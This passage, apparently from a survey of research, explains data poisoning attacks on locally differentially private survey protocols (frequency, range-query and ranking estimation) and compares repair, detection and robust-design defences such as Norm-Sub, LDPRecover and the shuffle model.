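|---|---|---|---|
| Ten target items together | 0% | 158% | 68% |
| Most popular item | 39% | 37% | 28% |
| Second | 14% | 13% | 4% |
| Third | 7.5% | 7% | 0% |

Norm-Sub more than halves the false total, but it removes every genuine item except the top two. It also replaces obviously impossible figures with ones that could be mistaken for a real result.

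Li and colleagues compare Norm-Sub with LDPRecover, which was designed for attacks and tries to separate the fake users' contribution from that of honest users. They perform about equally well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the basic rules about shares. Li and colleagues' own method adjusts mainly the small estimates and scales the large ones by a common factor, so it keeps more of the popular items. It has the lowest error in most tests without an attack, and under attack it does about as well as the others.

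A simpler method, Normalization, subtracts the smallest estimate from every estimate and rescales the results. It is often the best at limiting the attacker's gain, but its mean squared error is around 0.0001 even with no attack. That is an error of about one percentage point per item, while the average share among 1,024 items is about 0.1 percentage points.

### Range queries and rankings

Repair can do more harm when the survey asks how many people fall within a range, such as customers who spent between $50 and $100. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols*, Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025) study methods that divide the scale into small intervals and apply Norm-Sub to the estimates. The attacker inflates the estimates for intervals inside the target range until Norm-Sub reduces those outside it to zero. In their experiments, a fake user had 5 to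 10 times the influence of an ordinary one. If 10% of users were fake and each had five times the influence, they would raise an estimate from 10% to 60%. In one of the two main methods, the estimate could reach 100% if more than 15% of users were fake.

LDPRecover hardly reduced these errors, and it made the estimates much more variable even when nobody attacked. Detection worked better until the attackers adapted:

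- **Intervals arranged in a tree.** The server counts the 1s in each report. It caught the maximal gain attack almost every time and a more efficient attack 40% to 50% of the time. When attackers copied the honest distribution of 1s, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as with honest data.
- **Intervals arranged in a grid.** The server checks whether too many users chose the same hash function. Attackers who spread their choices over more functions evaded it about 90% of the time. This cost them some influence, especially at higher ε.

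*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who want to change the order of the items. Small changes in the counts can be enough. In one synthetic survey at ε = 1, the noise left the target items about 109 reports behind the leader. With 5,000 fake users and ten targets, the attacker could give each target 500 extra reports, enough to put all ten at the top.

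Normalization can't repair a ranking, because subtracting a constant and rescaling leaves the order unchanged. LDPRecover reduced the attackers' gain only slightly, and a version given the exact list of targeted items removed only part of it. With only noisy estimates of each item's share, the attackers still kept at least 90% of their gain, and with only the previous ranking and a rough range of shares, they kept at least 80%. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) extends this kind of attack to counts of triangles in social networks, which are groups of three people who are all connected to one another.

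### Giving each report less influence

A collector can also choose a survey method that is harder for fake users to exploit. Among the range-query methods that Liao and colleagues tested, attacks had the least effect on one in which each user sends a single bit and the server doesn't use Norm-Sub.

*Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) compares methods for surveys in which each person has numerical values for only a few of many items. With ε = 1 and up to 10% of users under attack, the error of a method based on unary encoding quickly rose to 1 on real data. A version based on GRR started with a larger error, but it grew slowly. The paper's new method had a small error that also grew slowly. But GRR isn't always safer. By Li and colleagues' formula, an attacker with ten targets at ε = 1 does more damage to GRR than to OUE once the list has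 more than about 63 items.

The amplification disappears if users don't add the noise themselves. In *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026), users send their answers without noise, and a system built on trusted processors protects those answers. A fake user can still lie, but gains nothing by skipping the randomisation. In the illness survey, 5% fake users would then add 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 instead of 53. However, people have to trust the processors with their real answers.
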